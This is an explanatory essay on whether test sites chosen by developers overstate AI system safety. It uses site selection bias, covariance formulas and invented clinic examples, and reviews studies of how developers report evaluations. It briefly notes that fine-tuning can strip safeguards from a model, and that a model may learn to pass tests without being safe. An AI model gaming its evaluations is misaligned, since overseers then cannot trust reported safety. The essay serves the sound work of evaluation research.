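# Do developer-chosen test environments systematically overstate AI system safety?

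## The question and its terms

Companies that build AI systems usually test them before wide release and usually choose where to test them. Suppose a developer pilots a diagnostic assistant in twelve well-run city clinics and reports that it missed a serious condition in 1.5 percent of visits. A rural clinic with two nurses, a poor internet connection and sicker patients then buys it. The miss rate there may be very different, even if every number in the developer's report is correct.

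Developers can pilot a system in an unusually favourable setting. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a study in 15 Nairobi clinics whose owner had, in OpenAI's description, a "uniquely strong focus on quality of care", so the results may overstate how safe the system would be in other clinics. Similar doubts apply to driverless cars that companies test on roads they have picked, and to chatbots that companies test on prompts they have written. But a developer can also pick tests that are harsher than ordinary use, so the fact that developers choose the tests doesn't by itself show that the results overstate safety.

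### Sites and failure rates

A *site*, a term from economics, is a setting in which people can test or use a system. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), a study of an energy-saving program that ran at many American utilities, describes a site as a combination of a population, a treatment as implemented there, and an economic environment. For an AI system, these are the people, the system as installed, and the surrounding conditions.

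In the rural clinic, the people are the patients and the nurses who type in the symptoms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) focuses mainly on people, arguing that safety depends on who uses a system and for what purpose, while most evaluations look at isolated prompts and responses. The system as installed includes the model version, the record software around it, and whatever the staff do when an alert appears. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is evidence about the model, the clinicians and the workflow together, since the clinicians may have been correcting the model's mistakes. The surrounding conditions include how common each disease is, how often the connection drops and how far away the nearest hospital is. A site can also be a stream of conversations with a chatbot,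 which has users, an installed system and surrounding conditions too.

The *target population* is all the sites or use that a safety claim covers. A *pilot* is a limited real-world use of a system before wide release, at sites picked for the purpose.

The *failure rate* is how often a system causes the harm or makes the error that the evaluator is counting, expressed as a share of uses or as a number per mile or per patient. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a model has no single failure rate, though people often speak as if it did. (Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior.) The rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, the method of provoking failures, the rule for scoring them, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the observed rate, even if the model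 stays the same.

### The operational profile

One reason failure rates differ between sites is that people ask for different things. Software engineers describe this with John Musa's idea of an *operational profile*, which lists the ways people use a system and how often each occurs in real use. Briand (2010), in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, works through the profile of a call-forwarding service that handles about 100,000 operations an hour. Fax calls make up 15 percent of them and phone-number entry 10 percent, while recovery from a hardware failure accounts for one operation in a million. A tester who draws test cases at random in these proportions can estimate how reliable the service will be for its customers.

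The overall failure rate is then the average of the failure rates for each kind of use, weighted by each kind's share of all use. The following example uses invented numbers for the diagnostic assistant.

| Setting | Routine visits: share, failure rate | Complicated visits: share, failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City clinics | 90%, 1% | 10%, 6% | 1.5% |
| Rural clinic, same performance on each kind of visit | 60%, 1% | 40%, 6% | 3.0% |
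| Rural clinic, worse performance on each kind of visit | 60%, 1.5% | 40%, 8% | 4.1% |

In the middle row, the tool is exactly as good at each kind of visit as it was in the city, but its failure rate still doubles. A buyer who knew the failure rate for each kind of visit and the local mix of visits could have predicted this. In the bottom row, the nurses write shorter notes and the connection sometimes fails, so the tool does worse on visits that look the same on paper. The buyer could not have found this problem by reweighting the city figures.

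Engineers can't settle an operational profile by writing it down once. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system that engineers tested using such a profile. The reliability they measured in the beta test, the trial before general release, differed from what they expected, and they attributed the gap to a difference in operational profile.

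### What a developer chooses

"The developer chose the test" can mean at least three things, and they are worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways.

*Test inputs* are the prompts, images or recorded cases that a developer chooses to put into the system. Briand separates testing that aims to find defects from testing that aims to estimate reliability, and notes that sampling from an operational profile (the distribution of inputs expected in use) is good for estimating reliability but not very effective for finding defects. An engineer looking for defects will choose strange and difficult cases, and the system may fail far more often on these than it does for users. For language models, the operational profile is also hard to determine. Mukundan and colleagues observe that what a user types next depends on the user, the model's last answer, the interface and the task. An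 evaluator can always write down a probability distribution over possible inputs, but needs evidence to show that future conversations will follow it.

A developer also chooses *partner organizations*, such as the twelve clinics. Choosing a clinic also determines which patients, staff, equipment and habits are part of the test. Because partners must agree, a pilot includes only clinics that the developer approached and that were willing and able to take part.

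A developer also chooses *places and hours of operation*, which matters most for machines that move around. A company can run its driverless cars in one city, in dry weather, at night. Engineers call the permitted roads, weather, speeds and hours the operating domain. This restriction causes no error if the company keeps to it after release, because the cars are then used in the same conditions in which they were tested. Errors can arise when the company, a regulator or a journalist applies the result to other roads.

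### The question

In these terms, the question is whether the expected failure rate at the sites developers choose is lower than the failure rate in the target population, across developers and not just in one case.

The word "expected" is there to set luck aside. A tool with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent will get through 200 independent visits without a single failure about one time in twenty, and a developer who reports zero failures after such a run has been fortunate, whatever the choice of clinics. More visits cure this problem. More visits to the same twelve clinics do nothing about the other one, which is that those clinics may differ from the rest. Kaur lists the two as separate conditions on any safety evaluation: the sample must be large enough, and the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment. (Kaur adds that passing must reflect a real safety property, as opposed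 to having learned to pass.)

The phrase "across developers" means that a single example cannot prove the claim. If one company piloted its system in its easiest market, that would show that the error can happen, but not that developers generally make it, since another company may have started in a difficult market in order to find problems early. If the errors run in both directions and roughly cancel, individual developer-chosen tests are unreliable but don't systematically overstate safety. A regulator could sensibly apply a fixed discount to every developer's figures if they all err in the same direction, but the discount would be useless or harmful if the errors are scattered.

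Allcott calls this systematic error site selection bias, which arises when a site's chance of being tested is correlated with the result found there. He uses "bias" to mean that results at tested sites differ systematically from results elsewhere, even if they are accurate for the tested sites, as the 1.5 percent at the twelve city clinics was. He allows that results at tested sites may be higher or lower than elsewhere. Capable partners may get more out of a program than the average organization would, while innovative partners may already run so many good programs that a new one adds little.

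A developer's own test data cannot answer the question, however carefully the developer collected them. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes this point about multi-site experiments, whose results alone cannot reveal the gap between the sites studied and the population of interest. Answering the question requires observing, or having good grounds to infer, what happens in environments the developer did not choose.

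### Safe for whom to use, and where

A developer's claim that "the assistant is safe" has no definite failure rate until someone names the target population. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using driverless cars. Companies file crash and testing reports with regulators, and readers then treat the reports as safety rankings. But developers may have picked different vehicles, routes and environments, so the reported rates reflect both the quality of the system and the test conditions. The paper concludes that the domain of a safety claim is "part of the claim itself".

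Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim or decision, then asks what evidence would support it. The contract specifies the capability in question, the amount of use over which failures are counted, the conditions the claim covers, how failures get recorded, and who has access to the data and chooses the comparison. This position paper supports the logic of the point but does not estimate how far any particular figure misleads.

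Outside AI, tying a safety claim to a particular environment is not new. Engineers use a safety case, a structured argument, to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry puts it. BSI, the British standards body, uses almost the same words for automated vehicles in *safety case* (2023). *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly calls for AI benchmarks to state explicitly which languages, jurisdictions and deployment contexts they do and do not represent.

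A buyer can easily confuse two claims. The first, that the system is safe where it was tested, is about the twelve city clinics, and the developer's data bear on it directly. The second, that the system is safe where the buyer will use it, is about the rural clinic and depends on *external validity*, the degree to which a result from the tested sites holds in the target population. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the people, circumstances, time period and workflow all have to carry over. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) scores well on a benchmark, deployers tend to assume that it is ready for the real world. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that public agencies often buy prediction tools that vendors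 developed for some other population or task, and that many of these agencies cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures to anticipate their own results.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction about test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it has to allow for which questions happened to be included. This distinction helps, but "similar questions" still means questions similar to the ones the benchmark's builders selected. If nobody in the city clinics ever described a snakebite, a larger set of similar cases won't include one either.

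### Absolute rates and comparisons

The claim discussed so far is *absolute*, that the assistant misses a serious condition in a certain percentage of visits. Developers also make *comparative* claims, that the system does better than people or an older tool. The choice of sites affects the two kinds of claim differently.

Suppose unaided staff in the city clinics miss a serious condition in 3 percent of visits, and staff with the assistant do so in 1.5 percent. In the rural clinic, where the work is harder, the rates are 8.2 percent and 4.1 percent. The city rates would badly underestimate the rural ones, but the assistant still halves the misses because the harder conditions raise both rates by the same factor.

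Allcott's conditions require that cancellation. Tested and untested sites may have different outcomes without the program, as long as the program's *effect* is unrelated to which sites get tested. Whether this holds can depend on how the effect is expressed. In the invented example, the ratio carries over from the city to the country but the difference does not, since the tool prevents 1.5 misses per hundred visits in the city and 4.1 in the country. Allcott found the same pattern in real data. Across 111 trials of the energy program, the effects varied 57 percent more, relative to their average, when he measured savings in units of electricity than when he measured them as a percentage of use. That result comes from one program in one industry, and it does not guarantee that ratios will carry over well for AI systems.

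The comparison can also fail to show a tool's value when the absolute rate looks fine, because excellent clinics leave little for a tool to correct. If unaided staff in the city had missed a serious condition in only 1.6 percent of visits, the developer would have had a flattering absolute rate but hardly any improvement to report, and the tool's real value might lie in the places the developer left out. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report both kinds of number for the Nairobi tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, from a later randomized trial in the same chain of clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hospital elsewhere that used the 2.2 percent as a forecast would be assuming that its patients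 were as healthy and its clinicians as skilled as those in the trial.

A comparison also needs a comparator that faced the same conditions, which is why Lin and colleagues included its construction in their contract. NIST notes that evaluations often lack relevant human or other non-AI baselines. Without one, readers have only an absolute rate and cannot tell how much of it is due to the site. Even with a sound comparison, a buyer still needs the absolute rate for some decisions. Halving the misses is a good reason for the rural clinic to prefer the assistant to unaided practice, but the clinic needs the absolute rate of 4.1 percent to decide how many patients the nurses should call back.

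## How the choice of sites biases a result

A developer with good data from twelve clinics usually wants to draw conclusions about a thousand. Allcott sets out four assumptions that would justify this. His model is about the effect of a program, which is a comparative claim, but a small change adapts it to an absolute failure rate.

### Allcott's four assumptions

For a single patient, T is 1 if the clinician has the diagnostic assistant and 0 if not. The patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) without it, but only one of them happens. The effect of the assistant on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). X is whatever the developer has recorded about the patient, such as age or whether the visit is complicated. D is 1 if the patient attends a tested clinic and 0 if the patient attends another clinic in the target population. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent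 of".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | T ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)), given X | Among similar patients, who gets the assistant has nothing to do with how they would have fared either way |
| Overlap | 0 < Pr(T = 1, given X) < 1 | Every type of patient has some chance of getting the assistant and some chance of going without |
| External unconfoundedness | D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)), given X | Among similar patients, those at tested clinics benefit as much as those elsewhere |
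| External overlap | 0 < Pr(D = 1, given X) < 1 | Every type of patient attends both tested and untested clinics |

A well-run randomized trial secures the first two assumptions, which concern what happens inside the tested clinics, but not the two "external" assumptions, which concern applying the results to the other clinics. If all four hold, the developer can estimate the effect for each type of patient at the tested clinics, then average those estimates, weighting each by that type's share of the target population.

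An absolute failure rate has no comparison group, so the first two assumptions are not needed and external unconfoundedness becomes D ⊥ Y(1), given X. This means that patients with the same X must suffer failures equally often at tested and untested clinics. This condition is usually harder to satisfy, because unrecorded differences in the severity of patients' illness no longer cancel out.

In the earlier table, external unconfoundedness held for the rural clinic where performance on each kind of visit was the same as in the city, once X included the kind of visit. It failed for the clinic with short notes and a bad connection, because X recorded neither. External overlap failed for the snakebite, and reweighting can't fix this because no city patient had a snakebite.

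### Why more trials don't remove the bias

Someone who carries a result from one clinic to one other clinic has to assume that the effect is the same at both, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. With many clinics on each side, a weaker assumption will do:

E[τ(x) at tested sites] = E[τ(x) at untested sites]

Here τ(x) is a site's average effect on people of type x, and E is the average over sites. Clinics may now differ by any amount, provided the differences average out, which is the main appeal of replication. But the differences average out only if the sites are chosen at random, or nearly so. A developer that repeats its trial in fifty more clinics, chosen the same way as the first twelve, gets a more precise estimate for the kind of clinic it tends to choose. In the energy program Allcott studied, ten large randomized trials still overstated the savings at the next 101 sites.

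Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, goes further by separating two errors. Suppose a researcher compares clinics that bought the assistant with clinics that didn't. The assistant may help the buyers more than it would help the average clinic, and the buyers may have had different failure rates to begin with. Randomizing patients within willing clinics removes the second error but not the first, which Ahlin notes "would remain after many replications".

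The two errors can also offset each other, which may leave the crude comparison closer to the truth than the randomized trial. Suppose half of all clinics buy the assistant, and it prevents two misses per hundred visits there but would prevent none at the other half. The true average is one. If the buyers also started out with one more miss per hundred than the others, the crude comparison gives one, which is right by accident, and a trial at the buyers gives two. Ahlin shows only that this can happen, for treatments risky enough that a site's managers would try to forecast the effect before agreeing. In Allcott's energy data, by contrast, trial results from other utilities were a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the same utility.

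### The size of the bias

*Purposive selection* means picking sites by judgment or convenience, without known selection probabilities. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, attributes the bias this can cause to the same correlation as Allcott does. Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart had earlier derived a formula for this bias, which the World Bank's *External validity as seen from other quantitative social sciences* describes. The derivation works as well for failure rates as for impacts.

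Let r be the failure rate at a site, p the chance that the developer tests that site, and E the average over all sites in the target population. The true rate is E(r). Sites with a high p turn up in the test more often, so the rate the developer should expect to measure is an average weighted by p, which is E(pr)/E(p). Subtracting the true rate gives

bias = E(pr)/E(p) − E(r) = [E(pr) − E(p)E(r)] / E(p) = Cov(p, r) / E(p)

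A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations (SD), so the same quantity is

bias = correlation of p and r × SD(r) × SD(p)/E(p)

If any of the three factors is zero, there is no bias.

The spread of failure rates, SD(r), is zero when the system fails equally often at every clinic, in which case any clinic is as good a test as any other. The spread is large when the system fails very often at only a few clinics.

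The relative spread of selection chances, SD(p)/E(p), is zero when every site has the same chance of being selected. It is very large when the developer was always going to pick the same few sites. If twelve clinics out of a thousand have a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0, it is about 9.

An unrepresentative set of sites biases the result only if the choice of sites is correlated with how often the system fails. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, examined 68 evaluations of British employment and welfare pilots. Officials repeatedly favored some districts, including those with heavier caseloads, but not those where a program was likely to look most effective.

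The sign of the correlation between a site's selection and its failure rate determines the direction of the error. If the developer tends to test sites with low failure rates, the correlation is negative and the measured rate is too low. Economists call this *positive* selection, because the program does better at the chosen sites than elsewhere, and they call the reverse *negative* selection. These terms are awkward for failure rates, because positive selection then means a negative correlation.

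Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows p for a given clinic. Olsen also describes the same bias in terms of how the tested sites differ from the population in characteristics that change the result. An outsider can check for some of these differences, for instance by comparing staffing levels, but only in characteristics that somebody has recorded.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a version that needs no selection chances at all. In Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, R takes the place of p and is simply 1 for a site that was in the sample and 0 for one that wasn't. The measured average minus the true average then equals Cov(R, r)/E(R) exactly, as a matter of algebra. Meng's identity describes the error in one actual sample, luck included, while the formula with p describes the error to expect over many repetitions of the same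 selection rule. (The formula with p is a slight approximation, because the number of tested sites varies from one repetition to the next.)

### A thousand clinics

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the target population is 1,000 clinics that each have the same number of visits. Each clinic's chance of being in the test depends on the developer's habits, as follows.

| Clinics | Failure rate | Chance of selection | Expected number tested |
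|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 60 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 0.04 | 12 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.01 | 1 |

The true failure rate is (600 × 0.5 + 300 × 1.5 + 100 × 6)/1,000, or 1.35 percent. The developer should expect to measure (60 × 0.5 + 12 × 1.5 + 1 × 6)/73, or about 0.74 percent, a little over half the true rate. The formula gives the same gap of −0.61 percentage points, which is the product of the correlation (−0.81), the spread in failure rates (1.61 points) and the relative spread in selection chances (0.47). Most of the gap comes from the hundred worst clinics, which account for 44 percent of all failures but contribute an average of one clinic to the test.

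If the developer expands the test tenfold under the same rule, the chances become 1.00, 0.40 and 0.10, and the developer tests 600, 120 and 10 clinics of the three kinds, 730 in all. The expected result is still (600 × 0.5 + 120 × 1.5 + 10 × 6)/730, or 0.74 percent. The test now includes nearly three quarters of all the clinics, but the bias hasn't changed, because multiplying every p by ten multiplies both Cov(p, r) and E(p) by ten. A bigger test would begin to reduce the bias only beyond this point, because the developer has no more easy clinics to add.

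The extra data do change how certain the developer feels. With 73 clinics in the expected proportions, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.91 percent. With 730 it runs from about 0.69 to 0.79 percent. Both intervals miss the true rate, and the larger test misses it with more confidence. Meng's phrase for this is "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". By comparison, just *seven* clinics drawn at random would have a typical error of about 0.61 points, the same as the 730. (Seven is still a bad sample. About half the time it would include none of the worst clinics. But its errors would average out over repeated draws.)

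Surveys of people have had the same problem. In early 2021 a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid vaccination in the United States, as Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues report in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. By the end of May its estimate of uptake was 70 percent, while the official figure was 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Even a small correlation can cause this problem. From a survey on the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. At that level, the answers of 2.3 million voters are about as accurate as those of a simple random sample of 400.

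Meng's correlations are much weaker than the −0.81 in the clinic example, partly because they relate the outcome to whether each person responded, not to a probability. If the developer always picks the same twelve clinics, the most flattering choice is twelve with a failure rate of 0.5 percent. That choice understates the true failure rate by 0.85 percentage points, yet the correlation is only about −0.06. A small correlation therefore doesn't rule out substantial bias when the test covers a small part of the population.

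The choice of sites can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A developer looking for trouble might give the easiest clinics a 0.01 chance of selection and the hardest a 0.10 chance, leaving the middle group at 0.04. The developer would then test 6, 12 and 10 clinics of the three kinds, and the expected measured failure rate would be (6 × 0.5 + 12 × 1.5 + 10 × 6)/28, or about 2.9 percent, more than twice the true rate. When failures are concentrated in a few bad places, a deliberately harsh test can have a larger error than a flattering one. The upward error here is 1.54 points, compared with the earlier downward error of 0.61. A test of this population can understate the failure rate by at most 0.85 points, because no clinic does better than 0.5 percent, but it can overstate it by as much as 4.65 points.

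### Errors that look similar

Suppose a pilot finds that the assistant has a failure rate of 0.74 percent, but after it goes on sale to all 1,000 clinics, the rate turns out to be 1.35 percent. Site selection bias would explain the gap, but so would several other errors.

One possible explanation is sampling error. An estimate from 73 randomly chosen clinics would typically be about 0.18 points too high or too low, and quadrupling the number of clinics would roughly halve that error. The shortfall of 0.61 points is more than three times the typical error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A second random sample would settle whether chance was the cause.

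Another is the selection of individuals within a site. A clinic might enroll only patients who sign a consent form, or only its keenest nurses might switch the assistant on. Vaganay distinguishes this from the choice of sites. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses an experiment on working from home at a Chinese firm. The researchers randomized among employees who had volunteered, and volunteers may well be better than their colleagues at motivating themselves. Choosing different firms would not have removed that bias. A developer who included every patient and nurse at twelve hand-picked clinics would eliminate selection within sites but leave site selection bias unchanged. Andrews and Oster use the same mathematics for both problems, since in either case some units are more likely than others to enter the experiment.

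Unlike a biased choice of sites, overfitting and test-data leakage make the figure wrong even for the tested clinics. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training data that don't recur in new cases. Leakage means that test cases, or near copies of them, got into the training data, so the model is partly recalling answers. Running the assistant on new patients at the same clinics checks for both problems. If the rate there rises from 0.74 percent toward 1.35 percent, the original measurement was faulty. If it stays at 0.74 percent while the national rate is 1.35 percent, the measurement was sound, and the error came from generalizing from those clinics to the rest.

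A developer that tunes its model at the pilot clinics may fit it to the way those clinics write notes. The model will then do well on new patients there but worse everywhere else. The bias formula assumes that each site's failure rate is fixed before anyone picks the sites, whereas here picking a site lowers its rate. Testing the finished model at clinics that played no part in building it, which medical researchers call *external validation*, would expose the problem, although the new clinics could still be unrepresentative.

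### A random draw from the customer list

A developer might respond to these concerns by choosing its test sites at random. For example, it could give each of the 365 clinics on its customer list a 20 percent chance of selection, then test the 73 or so selected. Would there still be site selection bias?

The bias depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that the assistant fails at a certain rate among its current customers, the customer list is the target population, every member has the same chance of selection, and the bias is zero. But suppose the claim covers all 1,000 clinics, and the list includes half of the easiest clinics (300), a fifth of the middle group (60) and a twentieth of the hardest (5). Multiplying those shares by the 20 percent draw gives overall selection chances of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, the same as in the earlier example, so the expected result is again 0.74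 percent.

Allcott's definition therefore applies to the wider claim. The selection took place when clinics became customers, before the developer drew a sample. The developer may not be to blame if the customers selected themselves, but the definition doesn't depend on who caused the correlation or why.

Survey statisticians would call the customer list a *sampling frame*, the list from which a sample is drawn. In *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments*, Pescott, Boyd and colleagues (2026) separate whether the frame matches the target population, which they call coverage, from whether the sample represents the frame. *Selection bias in web surveys* (2010) makes a similar distinction for online polls, between people who can't respond because they have little internet access and people who choose whether to take part. The distinction matters here because sampling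 more carefully from the customer list would not correct for the clinics missing from it.

Clinics drawn at random must also agree to take part. In a large American evaluation of job training in the 1980s, Allcott recounts, the evaluators had hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. A clinic's chance of being in the test is the product of its chances of being on the list, being drawn if listed, and agreeing if drawn, and randomizing equalizes only the chance of being drawn.

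Choosing test sites from a customer list can also make a system look less safe than it is. If the clinics most eager to buy a diagnostic assistant are the ones that can't find doctors, the list will be full of hard cases, and a random sample from it will overstate the failure rate at other clinics.

The random draw still stops the developer from choosing its favorites among its customers, and it supports a narrow claim about those customers. That claim soon goes out of date if the company is growing. In the example, the 635 clinics that have not yet bought the assistant would have an average failure rate of 1.7 percent. As they sign up, the rate among customers will rise from 0.74 to 1.35 percent without any change in the software.

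## Why a developer's choice may favor its system, and why it may not

The argument that developer-chosen tests overstate safety has four premises:

1. A system fails more often at some sites than at others.
2. Developers tend to pick sites where their systems fail less often.
3. Developers publish the resulting failure rate without correcting it for that choice.
4. Readers apply the published rate to sites that nobody tested.

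If the first two claims hold, the measured rate is too low. If the last two also hold, that error in the developer's data affects someone's decision. All four are empirical, and any of them could hold for some kinds of system but not others.

### Whether failure rates differ

A skeptic can object that software, unlike a job-training program, is the same everywhere, so the differences between clinics that buy the diagnostic assistant may be too small to matter.

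But a clinic installs more than the model, and the other parts can matter a great deal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a powerful harness (the software and tools around a model) and 63 percent with the benchmark's standard harness. Smaller changes matter too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a guide to training language models, lists scores of 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 from three outside organizations for one model on the same mathematics test. The lowest score reflects about 50 percent more errors than the highest, although some of that difference may be chance.

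These results measure test performance, not harm to patients. To find out whether the first premise holds for a given system, someone would have to run that system unchanged at many sites, with enough uses at each to distinguish real differences from chance. Medical researchers have done this for some diagnostic models.

### Reasons to pick easier sites

Developers can end up at easier sites without acting in bad faith. A pilot needs a partner that can sign a contract, install the software and train its staff, and an organization that does these things well probably does other things well. The developer also needs good data to count failures, so it looks for clinics with complete electronic records, which also help the assistant work better. Staff who volunteer for a pilot tend to be keen on the tool, and they may learn its weak spots and catch its mistakes.

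A cautious developer also releases its system in stages, starting where a mistake is least likely to hurt anyone, such as a clinic with a senior doctor nearby. This may bias the result more than the other habits do, because the developer chooses sites by how much harm it expects there. Releasing in stages is still responsible, and the first stage's figures are misleading only if someone applies them to later stages.

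Developers also have an incentive to choose environments where their systems do well, because a low failure rate helps a company win customers, investors and regulatory approval. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop AI models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't report environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. These interviews are evidence of motive, but they were about model evaluation in general, not the choice of pilot sites.

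### Reasons to pick harder ones

The main objection to the second premise is that developers have good reasons to look for faults. Faults cost less to fix before release than after, so engineers run stress tests and collect prompts that have caused failures. Testing on these cases usually makes the measured failure rate too high.

Even a test set of difficult prompts can make a new model's improvement over an old one look larger than it is. Suppose a model fails half the time, at random, on each of 1,000 borderline prompts. Engineers run every prompt once and keep the 500 or so that produced a failure. If they run the same model on those 500 again, it will fail on only about 250. A new model that is no better would therefore appear to have halved the failures.

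Legal liability can either encourage or discourage testing at the sites where a system performs worst. A company that expects to be sued over failures anywhere has a reason to find those sites first, but its records of failures could also become evidence against it. Reuel and colleagues think legal and reputational worries discourage disclosure, so they recommend safe harbors, which legally protect developers who report in good faith.

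Good clinics may also detect more failures. A clinic that follows up its patients will learn of missed diagnoses that a busier clinic would not, so its recorded failure rate could be higher even if its true rate is lower. If the developer fixes the faults found in a pilot, the pilot's failure rate applies to a worse version of the system than the one the developer later sells.

Tests of dangerous abilities are a special case because a developer's best effort makes the model look more dangerous. Forlini reports that OpenAI raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI later said that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A reader who used that score to judge the commercial product would have overestimated its risk.

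A company can also run harsh tests in private and publish the results of milder ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said that for real decisions they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in 11 developers' announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements. This could mean that each developer showed off its best results, or that the developers had different products to describe. Telling these explanations apart would require the scores that the developers left out.

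For pilots, the best evidence on the second premise would come from listing, before the pilot, every site the developer is considering, and then measuring failure rates at both the chosen and the rejected sites. Researchers have come closest to this with social programs and medical trials, where they could compare the first sites with later ones.

### What developers publish

One objection to the third premise is that developers do warn their readers, as OpenAI did about the Nairobi clinics. According to Forlini, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". But a reader can't use a warning to correct a number without the failure rate for each kind of use.

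Public reports often omit even the basic settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 180 cases, the model's developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score on the same benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' entries gave 16.6 percent of these settings, and the developers' entries gave none.

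In a 2025 study, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined who reports what about the social impacts of AI models. They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own and other companies' models. Annotators scored the detail of the reporting on seven topics from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). The topics were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

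First-party reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Third parties covered bias, sensitive content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but they could say little about labor conditions or costs because only the developers had the necessary information. Only about 8 percent of the developers' release reports mentioned labor conditions.

The difference in detail comes partly from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers by topic, so they included a paper on bias because it reported on bias, but they included developers' release reports regardless of what they covered. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how sound its test was, so a detailed report on an easy test can score higher than a vague report on a hard one.

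In the second 2025 study, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues examined whether companies test their models with or without safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. They reviewed what companies had published about the dangerous abilities of their models, mostly models from 2024.

| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
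|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief evaluation |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

These choices bias the results in opposite directions. Testing a system before safeguards are added shows a more dangerous system than the one most customers use, as in Anthropic's case, while testing it only afterward leaves out people who get around the safeguards. At the time of the review, Google's customers could retrain versions of Gemini 1.5 on data they chose, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. Those customers were part of the target population, but Google's published tests did not represent them.

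Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that if a model can't help anyone build a weapon even without safeguards, that result alone is enough for a safety case, and the company could stop testing there. They reply that the company should still check whether its safeguards work, because its next model may need them.

The third premise is the easiest of the four to check because the reports are public. A reviewer could sample them and count how many either describe the tested sites well enough for a reader to reweight the results or include an estimate the developer has already reweighted.

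### Choosing after the results are in

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer picks the sites in advance and publishes whatever results they produce. Choosing which finished results to publish can also bias a figure, even when every site is the same. Suppose the diagnostic assistant misses a serious condition in exactly 1.5 percent of visits everywhere, and the developer runs five trials of 1,000 visits each. By chance, the lowest miss rate among the five trials will be about 1.1 percent on average. If the developer publishes only that trial, it will typically understate the failure rate by more than a quarter.

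Larger trials reduce this error. With 10,000 visits in each trial, the best of five would show a failure rate of about 1.4 percent. But if the five trials took place at clinics with different true failure rates, larger trials would just identify the easiest clinic more reliably. This could happen even if the developer had drawn the five clinics at random.

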